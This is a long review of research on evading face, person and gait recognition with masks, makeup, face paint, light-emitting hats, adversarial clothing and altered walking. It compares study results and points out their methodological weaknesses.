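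These models were small and trained on pictures of 128 people, and the masked test included only nine people, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial software. At the stricter threshold, though, the whole-face model did better than the eye model, which suggests that software shouldn't rely on the eye area alone when it detects a mask.

Pararajasingham also tested real sunglasses on 24 people. With sunglasses, the best model ranked pairs correctly 90% of the time, slightly worse than the best result for masks and below the 95% for uncovered faces. With so few people, the difference between masks and sunglasses could easily be due to chance.

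None of the tests described here combined a mask with sunglasses or reported separate results for balaclavas, so these predictions are rough and based on how the software works. Software that relies on the eyes when it detects a mask would have very little to work with if sunglasses covered them, so the combination should defeat a live camera much more often than either item alone. It may also stop the software from finding a face. A balaclava that leaves the eyes showing resembles NIST's largest mask but also hides the forehead and hairline, so it should cause at least as many misses with the same software. Officers near the camera would also easily notice either outfit, and in some places they can order people to uncover their faces.

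## Makeup, glasses, hats and lights

*CV Dazzle*, the best-known attempt to avoid face recognition without a mask, began in 2010 as Harvey's master's thesis at New York University. It presents makeup and hairstyles that stop software from finding a face that people can still see plainly. It is named after the "dazzle" patterns that broke up the outlines of First World War warships.

Harvey targeted the Viola-Jones face detector, which was then widely used. It moved a window across the picture and checked, in 20 to 25 stages, whether the light and dark areas inside resembled a face. It relied on dark areas around the eyes, the bridge of the nose between them, a shadow under the nose, and symmetry between the two sides of the face. The detector rejected any window that failed a stage, so a design did not have to hide the whole face. Patches of light and dark makeup in unexpected places, or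 hair across one eye, could be enough to prevent detection.

Harvey tested five looks on still photographs against four versions of the detector. Four looks defeated every version, and the fifth defeated all but the one for faces in profile. The lighting resembled that of a passport photograph, and Harvey warns that overhead or more direct light would change the result.

Neural network detectors learn what a face looks like from many example pictures, so they do not depend on a short list of contrasts that these makeup designs can reverse. Harvey says security systems dropped Viola-Jones between about 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 has advised against the first five looks. Two looks from 2020 are meant to defeat neural networks, but Harvey gives no test results for them.

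*Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* reports that by 2016 Facebook's detector could find the face in an example of CV Dazzle makeup, though it missed others. It also found 96% of faces in sunglasses, 95% of those in hats and 91% of those partly covered by hair, compared with over 99% of bare faces. The paper adds that people remember distinctive faces more easily, so bold makeup that fails to prevent detection makes its wearer easier to identify.

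### Seven disguises and 39 people

Petrelli and colleagues made the fullest comparison of wearable disguises, starting from designers' ideas rather than known weaknesses in the software. In a two-hour workshop, six product designers produced 120 ideas. The researchers merged and cut these to 50, and in spring 2021 tested most of them on themselves against open-source software. Nineteen defeated every combination of software and camera. They concluded that the eyes and the bridge of the nose mattered most. Masks that left these visible failed, and so did most makeup.

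They turned the successful ideas into seven disguises:

- three snoods, which are tubes of thin tights fabric pulled up over the face, printed with blobs, lines or crosses
- a pair of dusty safety goggles
- glasses with points of visible light along the top of the frame
- a "halo hat", made of straw with a ring of white lights under the brim
- a "rainbow hat", a cap that shines moving coloured lights on the face

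In a first trial, 14 white volunteers wore each disguise past three cameras. One camera faced them at head height, as at a passport gate. There, both recognition models identified everyone without a disguise and more than 70% of people in most of the disguises. The second camera was high in the corner of a hall, as surveillance cameras often are. From that angle, the better model identified more than 70% of people only when their faces were bare or they wore the halo hat with its lights off. Disguises therefore caused many more failures when the camera had a poor view, as the tests of sunglasses and blur in the previous section also suggested.

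The main study, in July 2023, used only the gate, where disguises were least likely to work. It had 39 participants: 22 white people, nine brown people from India and eight black people from Nigeria. The gallery held one front-on photograph of each participant. The software compared two frames per second with the gallery and chose the most frequent match. Petrelli and colleagues ran every video through 54 combinations of detector, recognition model and distance measure, then reported the best combination for each disguise.

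In January 2024 the researchers ran the same videos through three newer models. They then retested one of these, QMagFace, with 3,000 strangers added to the gallery. The table gives the percentage of white participants identified correctly.

| Disguise | Best setup, 2023 | Best newer setup, 2024 | QMagFace, 39 faces | QMagFace, 3,000 more faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
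| Snood with crosses | 48 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| Snood with blobs | 33 | 90 | 71 | 30 |
| Snood with lines | 18 | 76 | 62 | 20 |
| Dusty goggles | 40 | 68 | 50 | 24 |
| Halo hat, lit | 55 | 45 | 32 | 24 |
| Halo hat, unlit | 82 | 91 | 86 | 90 |
| Glasses, lit | 59 | 73 | 55 | 57 |
| Glasses, unlit | 73 | 86 | 82 | 81 |
| Rainbow hat, lit | 68 | 76 | 57 | 65 |
| Rainbow hat, unlit | 64 | 100 | 76 | 85 |

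The snoods lost most of their effect between the first two columns, although the wearers and videos were the same. Someone who tested a snood at home in early 2023 would have had no warning of this. QMagFace's developers built it for difficult pictures, such as turned or partly hidden faces. The snoods were also thin enough to let some of the face show through, which may have helped.

The 2023 figures probably understate how well the snoods and goggles worked. For the snood with blobs, the best setup returned only six faces from all the white participants' videos, too few for its 33% to mean that it identified seven of the 22 people. The percentage apparently leaves out anyone for whom the software returned nothing, and that setup can have identified two people at most. Ranking setups by this percentage also favours one that returns very few matches and happens to get some right. The newer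 setup returned about 350 faces for the same snood, so the gap between 2023 and 2024 may be even wider than the table shows.

An operator normally runs one setup and can't choose the best one for each disguise after seeing the results. The first two columns therefore overstate how well the software performs, and the third is more realistic. With QMagFace alone, the figure for the snood with lines fell from 76% to 62%, and the figure for the lit halo hat fell from 45% to 32%.

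Other features of the study make the disguises look more effective than they would be against a police system. The researchers used only open-source software because they had promised participants that no company would receive their faces, and they acknowledge that commercial systems perform better. Even the newest models in the study are now more than three years old. The researchers used a good USB camera because they could not connect a surveillance camera to the software. With 22 white participants, each person accounts for four or five percentage points, so small differences between disguises mean little.

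Even without a disguise, some people were much harder for the software to identify than others. One white man was eight times as difficult to identify as the easiest white participant, although he had paused in front of the camera long enough for it to focus. Misses in the National Physical Laboratory's data also clustered among certain people.

### Why a larger gallery helped the disguises

Adding 3,000 strangers hardly changed accuracy on bare faces but made several disguises far more effective. For white participants, it cut accuracy from 95% to 68% in the snood with crosses, from 62% to 20% in the snood with lines, and from 50% to 24% in goggles.

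In this test, the right person had to match better than everyone else in the gallery. Suppose *q* is the chance that a random stranger's photograph matches a frame better than the right person's does. If the strangers are independent, the right person comes first among *N* of them with probability

(1 − q)ᴺ

For a bare face, *q* is tiny. If it were one in 100,000, the right person would almost always come first among 38 strangers, and 97% of the time among 3,000. A disguise raises *q* by removing detail that distinguishes its wearer from other people. If *q* rose to one in 2,000, the right person would still come first 98% of the time among 38 strangers, but only 22% of the time among 3,000. These values are only illustrations, but they show how a disguise that looks useless in a small test can work well against a larger gallery.

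The formula predicts a steady decline as the gallery grows, but Petrelli and colleagues found no significant difference between galleries of 1,000 and 3,000. Most of the decline seems to have come with the first 1,000 faces. That could happen if a disguise made some wearers easy to confuse with many strangers and left others distinctive, although about 20 people are too few to be sure.

Some accuracy figures, such as those for the unlit halo hat, rose slightly with the larger gallery. Part of this may be chance. Petrelli and colleagues also explain how majority voting can cause it. If a wrong person matches slightly more frames than the right person, some of those frames may match the added strangers instead, leaving the right person ahead.

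This result applies more directly to retrospective searches, which rank the whole gallery as this test did, than to live cameras, where a longer watchlist hardly changes the miss rate. Britain's national custody database is more than 6,000 times as large as the test's gallery of 3,000. But Petrelli and colleagues did not report how often the right person came second or tenth, so their figures overstate how well a snood would protect someone from a detective who looks past the first match.

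### The people whom the software named instead

A disguise can also cause the software to mistake the wearer for someone else. In the 2023 study, many of these mistaken matches were to a few participants. When white participants walked past undisguised, the software mistook them for a bearded man from India 55 times, compared with 20 times for the next most frequent person and 17 for the third. When they wore disguises, it mistook them for him about 950 times.

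Part of that increase arose because each participant made ten disguised walks for every undisguised one. At an unchanged rate, the 55 errors would have become about 550. The disguises therefore raised the rate at which the software named him by roughly 70%.

Petrelli and colleagues suggest that he has a "common face". But when they ran the newer models in 2024, the most frequent wrong answer was a different participant, a woman from India, so the name that comes up depends on the software as well as the face. The errors were also concentrated because the gallery held only 39 people. In a larger gallery they would spread over more people, but someone whose template resembles many partly hidden faces could still come up repeatedly in searches for masked suspects. Other people's disguises would then harm that person, who would have no way of knowing that their name had come up.

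### Light-emitting hats and glasses

The lit halo hat was the most effective disguise for white participants in the 2024 retest, with 45% identified. An older recognition model had done slightly better in 2023, at 55%, though the drop does not mean that recognition got worse. The hat kept its effect, while the snoods lost most of theirs. Much of the hat's effect came from its lights, which lowered accuracy by 27 points in 2023 and 46 points in 2024 when switched on. Petrelli and colleagues think bright light erases the nose and the outline of the face on light skin.

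They also conclude that the two light-emitting hats made black participants easier to recognise. Their own results do not support this:

| Black participants identified (%) | Best setup, 2023 | Best newer setup, 2024 | QMagFace, 39 faces | QMagFace, 3,000 more faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 88 | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Halo hat, unlit | 88 | 100 | 75 | 88 |
| Halo hat, lit | 75 | 88 | 75 | 75 |
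| Rainbow hat, unlit | 62 | 88 | 75 | 75 |
| Rainbow hat, lit | 75 | 88 | 75 | 75 |

Switching on the halo hat lowered accuracy in three of the four tests and never raised it. The rainbow hat raised accuracy only in 2023, from 62% to 75%, a difference of one person among eight participants. Neither hat made anyone easier to identify than a bare face did. The results support a weaker claim, that the halo hat protected black participants less than white ones, though this too is based on very few people.

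The glasses were less effective than the halo hat, partly because the researchers had changed the design. An early version shone ultraviolet light at the camera and worked well in various conditions, but it was bulky and full of wires. An infrared version failed in daylight with one of the cameras. The participants wore a more comfortable pair that used a little visible light. Petrelli and colleagues later said that putting the product ahead of the technology had been a mistake.

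Infrared light is attractive for this purpose because people can't see it, but many cameras filter it out. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) notes that these filters often defeat infrared devices, and that early infrared methods were aimed mainly at older recognition software. Facebook's detector found the face in an example picture of the Privacy Visor, a pair of glasses with infrared lamps. *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light* (2020) describes a hat with infrared lamps in the brim, which its inventors found less reliable when the wearer's face moved, as it would when walking down a street.

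Shops now sell glasses that reflect or absorb infrared light without any lamps. 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports a test in which one pair's coated lenses prevented an iPhone, which scans the face with infrared light, from recognising its owner. But street cameras use visible light in daylight, and clear lenses have to let that through. At night, reflective lenses might cause glare if a camera uses infrared lamps, but they cover only part of the face.

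Zenni discourages customers from using its lenses for anonymity, while Reflectacles markets its glasses specifically against surveillance, according to San Francisco Bay View's *Reflectacles review doubles as a privacy PSA for readers navigating biometric tracking*. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* (2026) describes another brand, priced at $70 to $100 a pair, and gives the company's explanation of why the glasses should work but reports no test. There appears to be no controlled trial of these products against a police camera.

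### Ordinary makeup and computed makeup

Makeup would be a useful countermeasure if it worked, because it leaves the face uncovered and need not look odd. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues tested it on live video in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021). Twenty people in their twenties, half of them women, walked down a corridor past two cameras. Each walked once without makeup, once with ordinary makeup in randomly chosen places, and once with makeup the researchers had designed by computer for that person's face. A makeup artist applied both kinds, using everyday colours.

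To design the computed makeup, the researchers used a recognition model to find which parts of a person's face mattered most for identification. They added makeup to those parts of a photograph and repeated the process until the model no longer recognised the person. They then tested the makeup against a different model, ArcFace, so the design did not depend on access to the system it had to defeat.

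In frames where it found a face, ArcFace recognised participants 48% of the time when they wore no makeup, 34% with ordinary makeup and 1.2% with the computed makeup. Ordinary makeup is the low-tech countermeasure here, and it gave less protection than the 34% suggests. The system raised an alert once it had recognised someone in seven frames, and each person was in view for dozens, so most participants in ordinary makeup still set off an alert at both cameras.

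One woman got past both cameras wearing ordinary makeup. Her percentages are consistent with about four recognised frames at one camera and one at the other. But the system had recognised her in only 35% of frames without makeup, so she was already harder than average to identify. For most people, ordinary makeup made a match in each frame less likely but did not prevent identification over the whole walk.

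The computed makeup worked much better, but it was not low-tech, because it needed a recognition model, software and a makeup artist who could copy the result. More recently, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove part of that difficulty in *Adversarial Camouflage* by computing one pattern of stripes and chevrons that anyone could wear and that would confuse many recognition models on many faces. They varied its width, angle and colours and kept the changes that made the software rate pictures of the same person as less similar. Painting it on a face took five to ten minutes.

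The best computer-designed face paint pattern reduced average accuracy across ten models to 26% when an image generator added the paint to photographs, but only to 80% when people wore it. The test on real faces used 1,120 photographs of 20 volunteers in several poses, at two distances, with and without paint. Accuracy was 99.5% on bare faces and 95% with a random pattern, so face paint had little effect unless a computer had designed it.

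Individual models varied widely around the average. Two versions of FaceNet, an older model, recognised only 49% and 55% of people in the best pattern, while five of the ten models stayed above 90%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe the resistant models as larger networks and vision transformers, a newer type of neural network. Size does not fully explain the result, because among three networks of the same family trained on the same data, the smallest scored 97%, the middle one 80% and the largest 95%.

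Computed makeup almost eliminated recognition in the corridor but had little effect on half of the models in the newer test. Guetta and colleagues designed the makeup separately for each person, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues used the same pattern on everyone. The corridor video was much harder for the software, which failed on more than half of the frames even without makeup. The 2026 photographs were sharp and evenly lit, each person's were all taken on one day, and the researchers set the thresholds using the same volunteers' bare faces. Conditions at a street camera fall somewhere between the two, so the paint would probably work better there than the 80% figure indicates. Several volunteers also could not unlock their phones while wearing it, which suggests that a strict threshold helps the wearer.

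Face paint has another weakness that software tests do not measure. *Face De-Identification* (2026) points out that a physical disguise has to keep working as angle, distance, movement, light and weather change, because nobody can readjust it for each camera. Bold stripes also attract the attention of nearby officers, and researchers are developing software to detect disguise makeup. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity. They present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, which would work only if many people wore it at once.

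## Clothing printed to confuse cameras

Printed shirts are easier to put on than face paint, and sellers often present them as protection against surveillance cameras in general. Bill Swearingen, whose brand noRecognition raised money from the public in summer 2026, wants patterns that confuse person detection, face detection and face recognition (Wilmore, *No Recognition*, 2026). These are separate tasks, and a pattern that defeats one may have no effect on the others.

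### Bodies, faces and false faces

Most research on printed clothing tries to make person detectors miss the wearer. A person detector draws a box around each human body in a picture. Operators can use it to count people, follow someone through a scene or raise an alarm when anyone enters an area. Face recognition systems usually look for faces directly, so someone whose shirt hides them from a person detector can still be easy to identify. These systems crop the picture to the face before matching it, so a pattern on a shirt doesn't affect the match.

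Other designs are meant to flood a system with false data. The designer Kate Rose prints number plates on clothes. She told Digital Trends that one wearer could make plate-reading cameras record 10 to 50 false plates, which cost money to store and analyse.

Clothing printed with faces could confuse face recognition, but it doesn't hide the wearer. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source detectors on pictures of eight people in 100 T-shirts, each printed with a face. The detectors found the printed face over 99% of the time. They also found the wearer's real face in every picture taken in a normal pose, in 97% of those where the wearer had a mask on, and in 8% of those where the wearer's hands covered their face.

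A live camera would therefore search its watchlist for both faces. At the false alert rate of 0.017% that the National Physical Laboratory measured, a shirt with 20 strangers' faces would cause about one false alert for every 300 times its wearer passed the camera. A great many people would have to wear such shirts to burden an operator, and the system could still match each of them.

### How a pattern is computed

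A person detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and reports a person if the score is above a threshold. To compute an adversarial pattern, researchers usually start with a detector whose internal calculations they can inspect. A computer adds a trial pattern to pictures of people, works out which small changes in colour would lower the score, makes those changes and repeats the process many times. It also varies the light, distance and angle. In symbols, it looks for the pattern *p* that minimises

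average of c(x, p, t) over x and t

where *c* is the detector's confidence that it sees a person, *x* is a picture and *t* is a set of viewing conditions.

The pattern is designed to lower one detector's score, *c*. A detector with a different structure or training responds to other details, so the same pattern may hardly lower its score unless the two detectors share a weakness. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) measured how well patterns work on other detectors, using simulations of clothing for heat-sensing cameras. Patterns computed against one detector hid people from others about 26% to 58% of the time, while patterns computed against several detectors at once did so 70% to 80% of the time.

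A detector's name is a poor guide to whether a pattern will work against it. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) computed a pattern against YOLOv8, a detector in the widely used YOLO family. In simulation, the pattern succeeded 76% of the time against the older YOLOv5 and 63% against the newer YOLO26, but 97% against FCOS, which belongs to a different family.

### From a cardboard sign to whole outfits

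In 2019 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium made a printed cardboard sign that hid the person holding it from a YOLO detector. The design spread widely online and probably encouraged the first T-shirts sold for this purpose, according to Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras*. Cloth bends, but the Leuven team had tested only the rigid sign.

A team that included researchers at Northeastern University then designed a T-shirt pattern that accounted for the fabric bending. Ibsen and colleagues report that it had a 57% success rate against YOLOv2 in physical tests. VentureBeat reported that the rate fell when two or more people were in view. Patterns that covered only part of a garment could also become far less effective when the camera's angle changed. To address this, *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) presented a pattern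 that covered the whole garment.

Later tests show that the Leuven pattern now gives little protection. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, YOLOv5 missed 12.6% of people with the pattern on their clothes and 12.8% of people in random camouflage. Repeating the Leuven pattern over all the clothing raised the miss rate to 62%, so coverage matters a great deal, although random camouflage covered just as much cloth and had little effect. In *VFACamou* (2026), the Leuven pattern scored 48% against YOLOv8 and 0.1% against YOLOv9, so a software update from one to the other would have removed almost all of its protection.

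### Distance and angle

Wang and colleagues simulated their own pattern on a shirt and trousers at several distances. The last column below uses random camouflage as a baseline to correct for people the detector would have missed anyway.

| Distance | Missed in AdvTiles clothing (%) | Missed in random camouflage (%) | Hidden, of those otherwise detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 96 | 17 | 95 |
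| 4.5 m | 94 | 24 | 93 |
| 6 m | 93 | 30 | 90 |
| 7.5 m | 72 | 30 | 60 |
| 9 m | 61 | 32 | 42 |

At 9 metres the detector missed a third of the people in random camouflage, so the pattern is less effective at that distance than its fairly high success rate suggests. Success hardly depended on which way the wearer faced, and fell only from 99% to 89% as the camera's downward angle increased from 5 to 30 degrees. Wang and colleagues also had the clothes made. In physical tests they report success above 90% from most directions, with almost no effect from ordinary camouflage.

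These distances depend on how much of the pattern's detail reaches the detector. The simulated pictures were only 416 pixels wide. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, filmed at much higher resolution and found that their T-shirt worked up to about 30 metres away, though only within 35 degrees of face-on. Beyond 30 metres, the pattern became too small and blurred for ordinary cameras. Some physical tests are weak evidence about surveillance because the camera was so close. The "far-range" tests in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) were at one and a half metres, and the closest were at half a metre.

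The detection threshold matters here, as it does in face recognition. In one example, Long and colleagues' shirt lowered the detector's confidence from 0.85 to below 0.4. They counted any score under 0.5 as a success, but another team used a threshold of 0.3, which would still count a score of 0.35 as a detection. An operator could also lower the threshold.

### Folds, movement and unfamiliar models

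The most informative physical test used moving people. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) printed a shirt, trousers and a hat with a pattern computed to evade the detector YOLOv3, then recorded 200 video clips indoors and outdoors. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames, but in only 40% of clips did it miss the wearer from start to finish. The second figure is the relevant one for an alarm that goes off whenever a person appears, because detection in a single frame can trigger it.

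If each frame had an independent 14% chance of detection, nearly every clip longer than a few seconds would have contained a detection. The outfit's failures therefore clustered, and it seems to have worked well in some conditions and badly in others. A wearer would not know which conditions applied at a given camera.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the outfit on detectors they had not used to compute the pattern. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the wearer.

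| Detector | Simulation | Real clothes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to compute the pattern) | 95 | 86 |
| YOLOv8 | 95 | 84 |
| YOLOX | 85 | 81 |
| SSD | 88 | 70 |
| Deformable DETR | 91 | 63 |

In simulation, the pattern seems to transfer almost perfectly to other detectors. On real cloth, it lost 9 points against the detector it was designed for and 28 against Deformable DETR, which has a quite different structure. Simulation may therefore overstate real success more for detectors the pattern wasn't designed for.

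Much of the result depended on details a shopper could not judge. When Zhou and colleagues designed a pattern without simulating how cloth moves, its success on real clothes fell to 57% of frames and 2% of whole clips. Removing the hat from the full outfit cut its success to 62% of frames and 12.5% of clips, probably because the head is a strong sign that a person is present.

The cameras in these simulations were angled steeply downward, at 40 to 70 degrees. The weakest older pattern succeeded in 7% of frames at 40 degrees and in over half at 70, which suggests that detectors are less reliable when people are seen from above, whatever they wear. The patterns could succeed less often against a street camera with a shallower view.

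Failures in physical tests may be more common than the literature suggests, since researchers have little reason to publish them. In a blog post for the contractor Two Six Technologies, a researcher describes two designs that worked in simulation but failed on a person because the simulation had missed how materials wrap, bend and cast shadows. *Face De-Identification* notes that early patterns also lost much of their effect after passing through a real lens, sensor and video compression.

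Clothing can also work against cameras that combine colour and heat images. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports success in tests with five volunteers in groups of two to four, using ordinary and random-pattern clothes for comparison. But such garments need special materials, and ordinary printed shirts do not change the wearer's heat signature.

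### Clothes on sale in 2026

Swearingen introduced noRecognition at the Def Con security conference in August 2026. The range included a T-shirt, a hoodie and a neck gaiter. By 4 September, his campaign had raised $194,103 from 1,138 people, against a goal of $5,000, according to rawveg's *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026).

Swearingen's clothing was publicized as having patterns that could scramble 11 computer vision models, Fast Company reported in *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He based the designs on 31.7 million digital tests. Swearingen himself was more modest, saying he had beaten every model he had tested but was still looking for one pattern that worked on many at once. He also told the Shared Security Podcast that person detection and face recognition are different problems.

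*DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand account of the research on the hobby site hamradio.my, lists the 11 models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. One of the person detectors came from the software of a camera in commercial use. Patterns covering a whole garment hid people from that detector in 148 of 240 simulated tests (62%), compared with 90% for a public version of YOLOv5. The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, which is a better control than many academic papers use.

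Testing a real camera's model makes the experiment more realistic, but the pictures were still simulated. A T-shirt also covers less than a full outfit, and the results without a hat in the study by Zhou and colleagues suggest that coverage could matter a lot. The gaiter covers part of the face when pulled up, but a plain one would too.

noRecognition's first public test on a working camera did not involve clothing. Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a Toyota in one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, an American surveillance company. He told reporters that they had proved it was effective, according to TechSpot. Software that fails to recognise a wrapped car may still detect a person in a hoodie.

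In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the journalist Koebler (2026) reports watching a demonstration of another design, a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert. This is evidence that the shirt can work, but it doesn't show how often. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of any printed garment on a deployed system.

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that these products are "mostly security theater", meaning they make people feel safer without protecting them. He adds that even a good test would not guarantee that a garment would still work after the next software update. The old Leuven pattern's scores against YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 support this point.

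### Attracting attention

Like bold face paint, printed clothing can draw the attention of people nearby, including guards who would have ignored the wearer in a grey coat. Long and colleagues write that most adversarial patterns have strong colours and contrasts that make them impractical in everyday settings. One of Schneier's readers compared the clothes to wearing full camouflage in a supermarket.

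Designers have tried to make the patterns look more ordinary. Wang and colleagues made theirs resemble normal camouflage, and Zhou and colleagues started from photographs of existing clothes. The T-shirt by Long and colleagues looks plain black until the wearer heats it, and then a bold pattern appears within 50 seconds. The shirt attracts less attention than one with a permanent pattern while the wearer approaches a camera, but not once the pattern is showing.

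Some wearers and designers reply that being noticed is part of the purpose. A critic quoted by Schneier says that the products are untested but that the clothes are still "a visible sign of resistance". Rose hopes her designs will start conversations and teach people how surveillance works. Making a political point is a good reason to wear such clothes whether or not they fool any software, but it doesn't help someone who needs to go unnoticed.

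Fast Company reports that each noRecognition garment will have a pattern generated for a single person. This adds a risk for the wearer, because anyone who notices the pattern in one recording can look for it in others.

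## Changing the way one walks

Clothes also affect gait recognition, because most gait systems identify people by their outline. Someone trying to avoid recognition can change clothes, walk differently, or do both. Researchers have often measured the effect of clothes, but hardly ever the effect of a deliberately altered walk.

### From video to a template

*DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three usual inputs to a gait recognition system. Two of them record the shape of the body: a silhouette, typically 64 by 64 pixels, and a body model, which is a mesh of 6,890 points. The third, a pose, gives the positions of 17 joints and records little of the body's shape.

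A neural network then measures features of each frame, combines them over the whole walk and produces a separate list of numbers for each horizontal strip of the body. These lists make up the template. Methods differ in how much movement survives when they combine the frames. GaitSet, a well-known method from 2019, keeps only the highest value that each feature reaches:

f = max of h(x) over all frames x

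where *h(x)* is the value of a feature in frame *x*, and *f* is the value that goes into the template. The order of the frames and the time spent in each position make no difference. Someone who lingered on one foot but otherwise moved through the usual positions would get almost the same template. Many newer methods also measure how the outline changes from frame to frame, so a change of rhythm could affect them more.

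*Vision-based techniques for gait recognition* (2020) divides gait features into static ones, such as height, stride length and the size of the outline, and dynamic ones, such as the frequency and timing of movements. A limp mostly changes the timing, but it may also shorten the stride.

### Coats, bags and uncontrolled footage

Researchers usually report how often the system ranks the right person first among everyone in the gallery. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a silhouette method on five standard video collections. The table gives the percentage of correct first matches for three of them. CASIA-B shows people walking indoors, CCPG focuses on clothing changes, and SUSTech1K has less controlled conditions.

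| Collection | People in the test | Ordinary walk | With a bag | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 50 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 88.6 |
| CCPG | 100 | not reported | 92.7 | 82.8 |
| SUSTech1K | 800 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 64.0 |

Carrying a bag makes little difference. Putting on a coat lowers accuracy by 10 points in CASIA-B. Changing clothes lowers it by 27 points in SUSTech1K, where the system missed about 30% of the people it would otherwise have ranked first. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy, 64.8%, for changed clothes in SUSTech1K. None of these people were trying to hide. A coat chosen to disguise the figure might work better, but the tests didn't measure this.

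The other two collections, Gait3D and GREW, consist of uncontrolled footage. Gait3D contains more than 25,000 walks by 4,000 people, recorded by 39 cameras, according to *Beyond Motion Pattern* (2025). Researchers train on most of these people and test on the remaining 1,000, while the GREW test includes 6,000 people. Huang and colleagues' method ranked the right person first 76.3% of the time on Gait3D and 81.2% on GREW. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a slightly better result on Gait3D, 78.3%, and an equal one on GREW. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 76.7% and 81.0%. GaitSet scored 37% and 46%, so accuracy has improved greatly since 2019.

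Even without a disguise, the best gait-recognition methods fail to rank the right person first for about one walker in five. A live system would miss more because it needs a threshold to reject strangers, whereas everyone in these tests is in the gallery of known people. A detective checking a ranked list could still find someone who wasn't ranked first. On the GREW dataset, the right person was among the first ten 92.7% of the time, so a disguise that only pushed its wearer out of first place might not help much.

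Darkness has a larger effect than any change of clothes. At night, Huang and colleagues' silhouette method put the right person first in 28% of SUSTech1K searches. SkeletonGait, a pose-based method, did so in 50%, although it did worse than the silhouette method in daylight. The silhouette method probably does badly at night because a clean outline is hard to extract from a dark picture.

### How much of a walk is really body shape

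Movement alone can identify people to some extent. Bouchrika and Nixon's *Exploratory Factor Analysis of Gait Recognition* (2008) used movement features to recognise 73.4% of 440 samples that included changes in walking conditions.

Modern systems do much better when they also use the body's outline. Duan and colleagues report the best results for a method based on pose alone, averaging 68% on both CCPG and SUSTech1K. Huang and colleagues' silhouette method averaged 87% and 86%. Missing body shape probably explains much of the gap, but pose methods also do worse when software puts the joints in the wrong place.

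GaitSet's results also suggest that a person who changes only the rhythm of their steps leaves a system plenty of other information for recognizing them. GaitSet ignores the order of the frames, yet on Gait3D it scored 37%, compared with 28% and 30% for two slightly later methods that give more weight to movement over time. The three scored about the same on GREW.

Experiments on impersonation also suggest that shape matters. *Robust Analytics for Video-Based Gait Biometrics* (2021) describes work from 2013 in which people could fool a silhouette system without having to learn the target's walk, by choosing a target of similar build and wearing similar clothes.

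### People who tried to disguise their walk

The most informative experiment on deliberate disguise used human viewers instead of software. For *Person Recognition from Dynamic Events* (2005), Richardson and Johnston filmed 50 men walking normally and then imitating a 70-year-old's walk. The men wore tight black clothes with 12 reflective dots, so that only the dots were visible on screen. Fifty viewers watched pairs of clips, one natural and one disguised, and judged whether both showed the same man. When the clips showed different men, the two were closely matched for height and weight.

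Viewers were right 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised the same man in 75% of the pairs where he appeared twice, but mistook two different men for one in 36% of the other pairs. In a repeat with 15 viewers and poorer video, accuracy fell to 60%. Viewers did no better than guessing with still pictures of the dots, so the useful information came from movement.

A new group of 50 viewers then watched pairs of clips chosen to differ mainly in how the men shifted their weight from step to step, for example by swaying sideways or bouncing up and down. The table shows how often the viewers thought both clips showed the same man.

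| | Same weight shift | Different weight shift |
|---|---|---|
| One man in both clips | 70% | 49% |
| Two different men | 54% | 32% |

Changing the weight shift made a man much harder to recognise. But whether or not it changed, viewers were about 16 percentage points more likely to answer "same" when they were watching one man than when they were watching two. Other aspects of his movement must have helped viewers recognise him. Weight shift had a much weaker effect on recognising the same man in the first two experiments, so the effect may depend on which clips viewers see.

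This is fairly good evidence that acting old doesn't remove all identifying movement. It is weaker evidence of how well people, let alone software, could pick a disguised man out of a crowd, because viewers compared only two clips at a time. *Critical review of the use and scientific basis of forensic gait analysis* (van Mastrigt, Celie and colleagues, 2018) cites another study in which people did no better than guessing at telling strangers apart by their walk.

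Imitating a particular person is harder than walking unlike oneself. *Robust Analytics for Video-Based Gait Biometrics* summarises a 2010 study of 50 people in which each reached a "plateau", a limit to how closely they could copy someone else's walk. An earlier study of 100 people found that impostors were a greater threat if they knew the target's walk well and had similar proportions. Both studies used body-worn sensors. The results suggest that it would be hard to be identified as a chosen person by copying their walk, but not that it is hard to avoid being identified as oneself.

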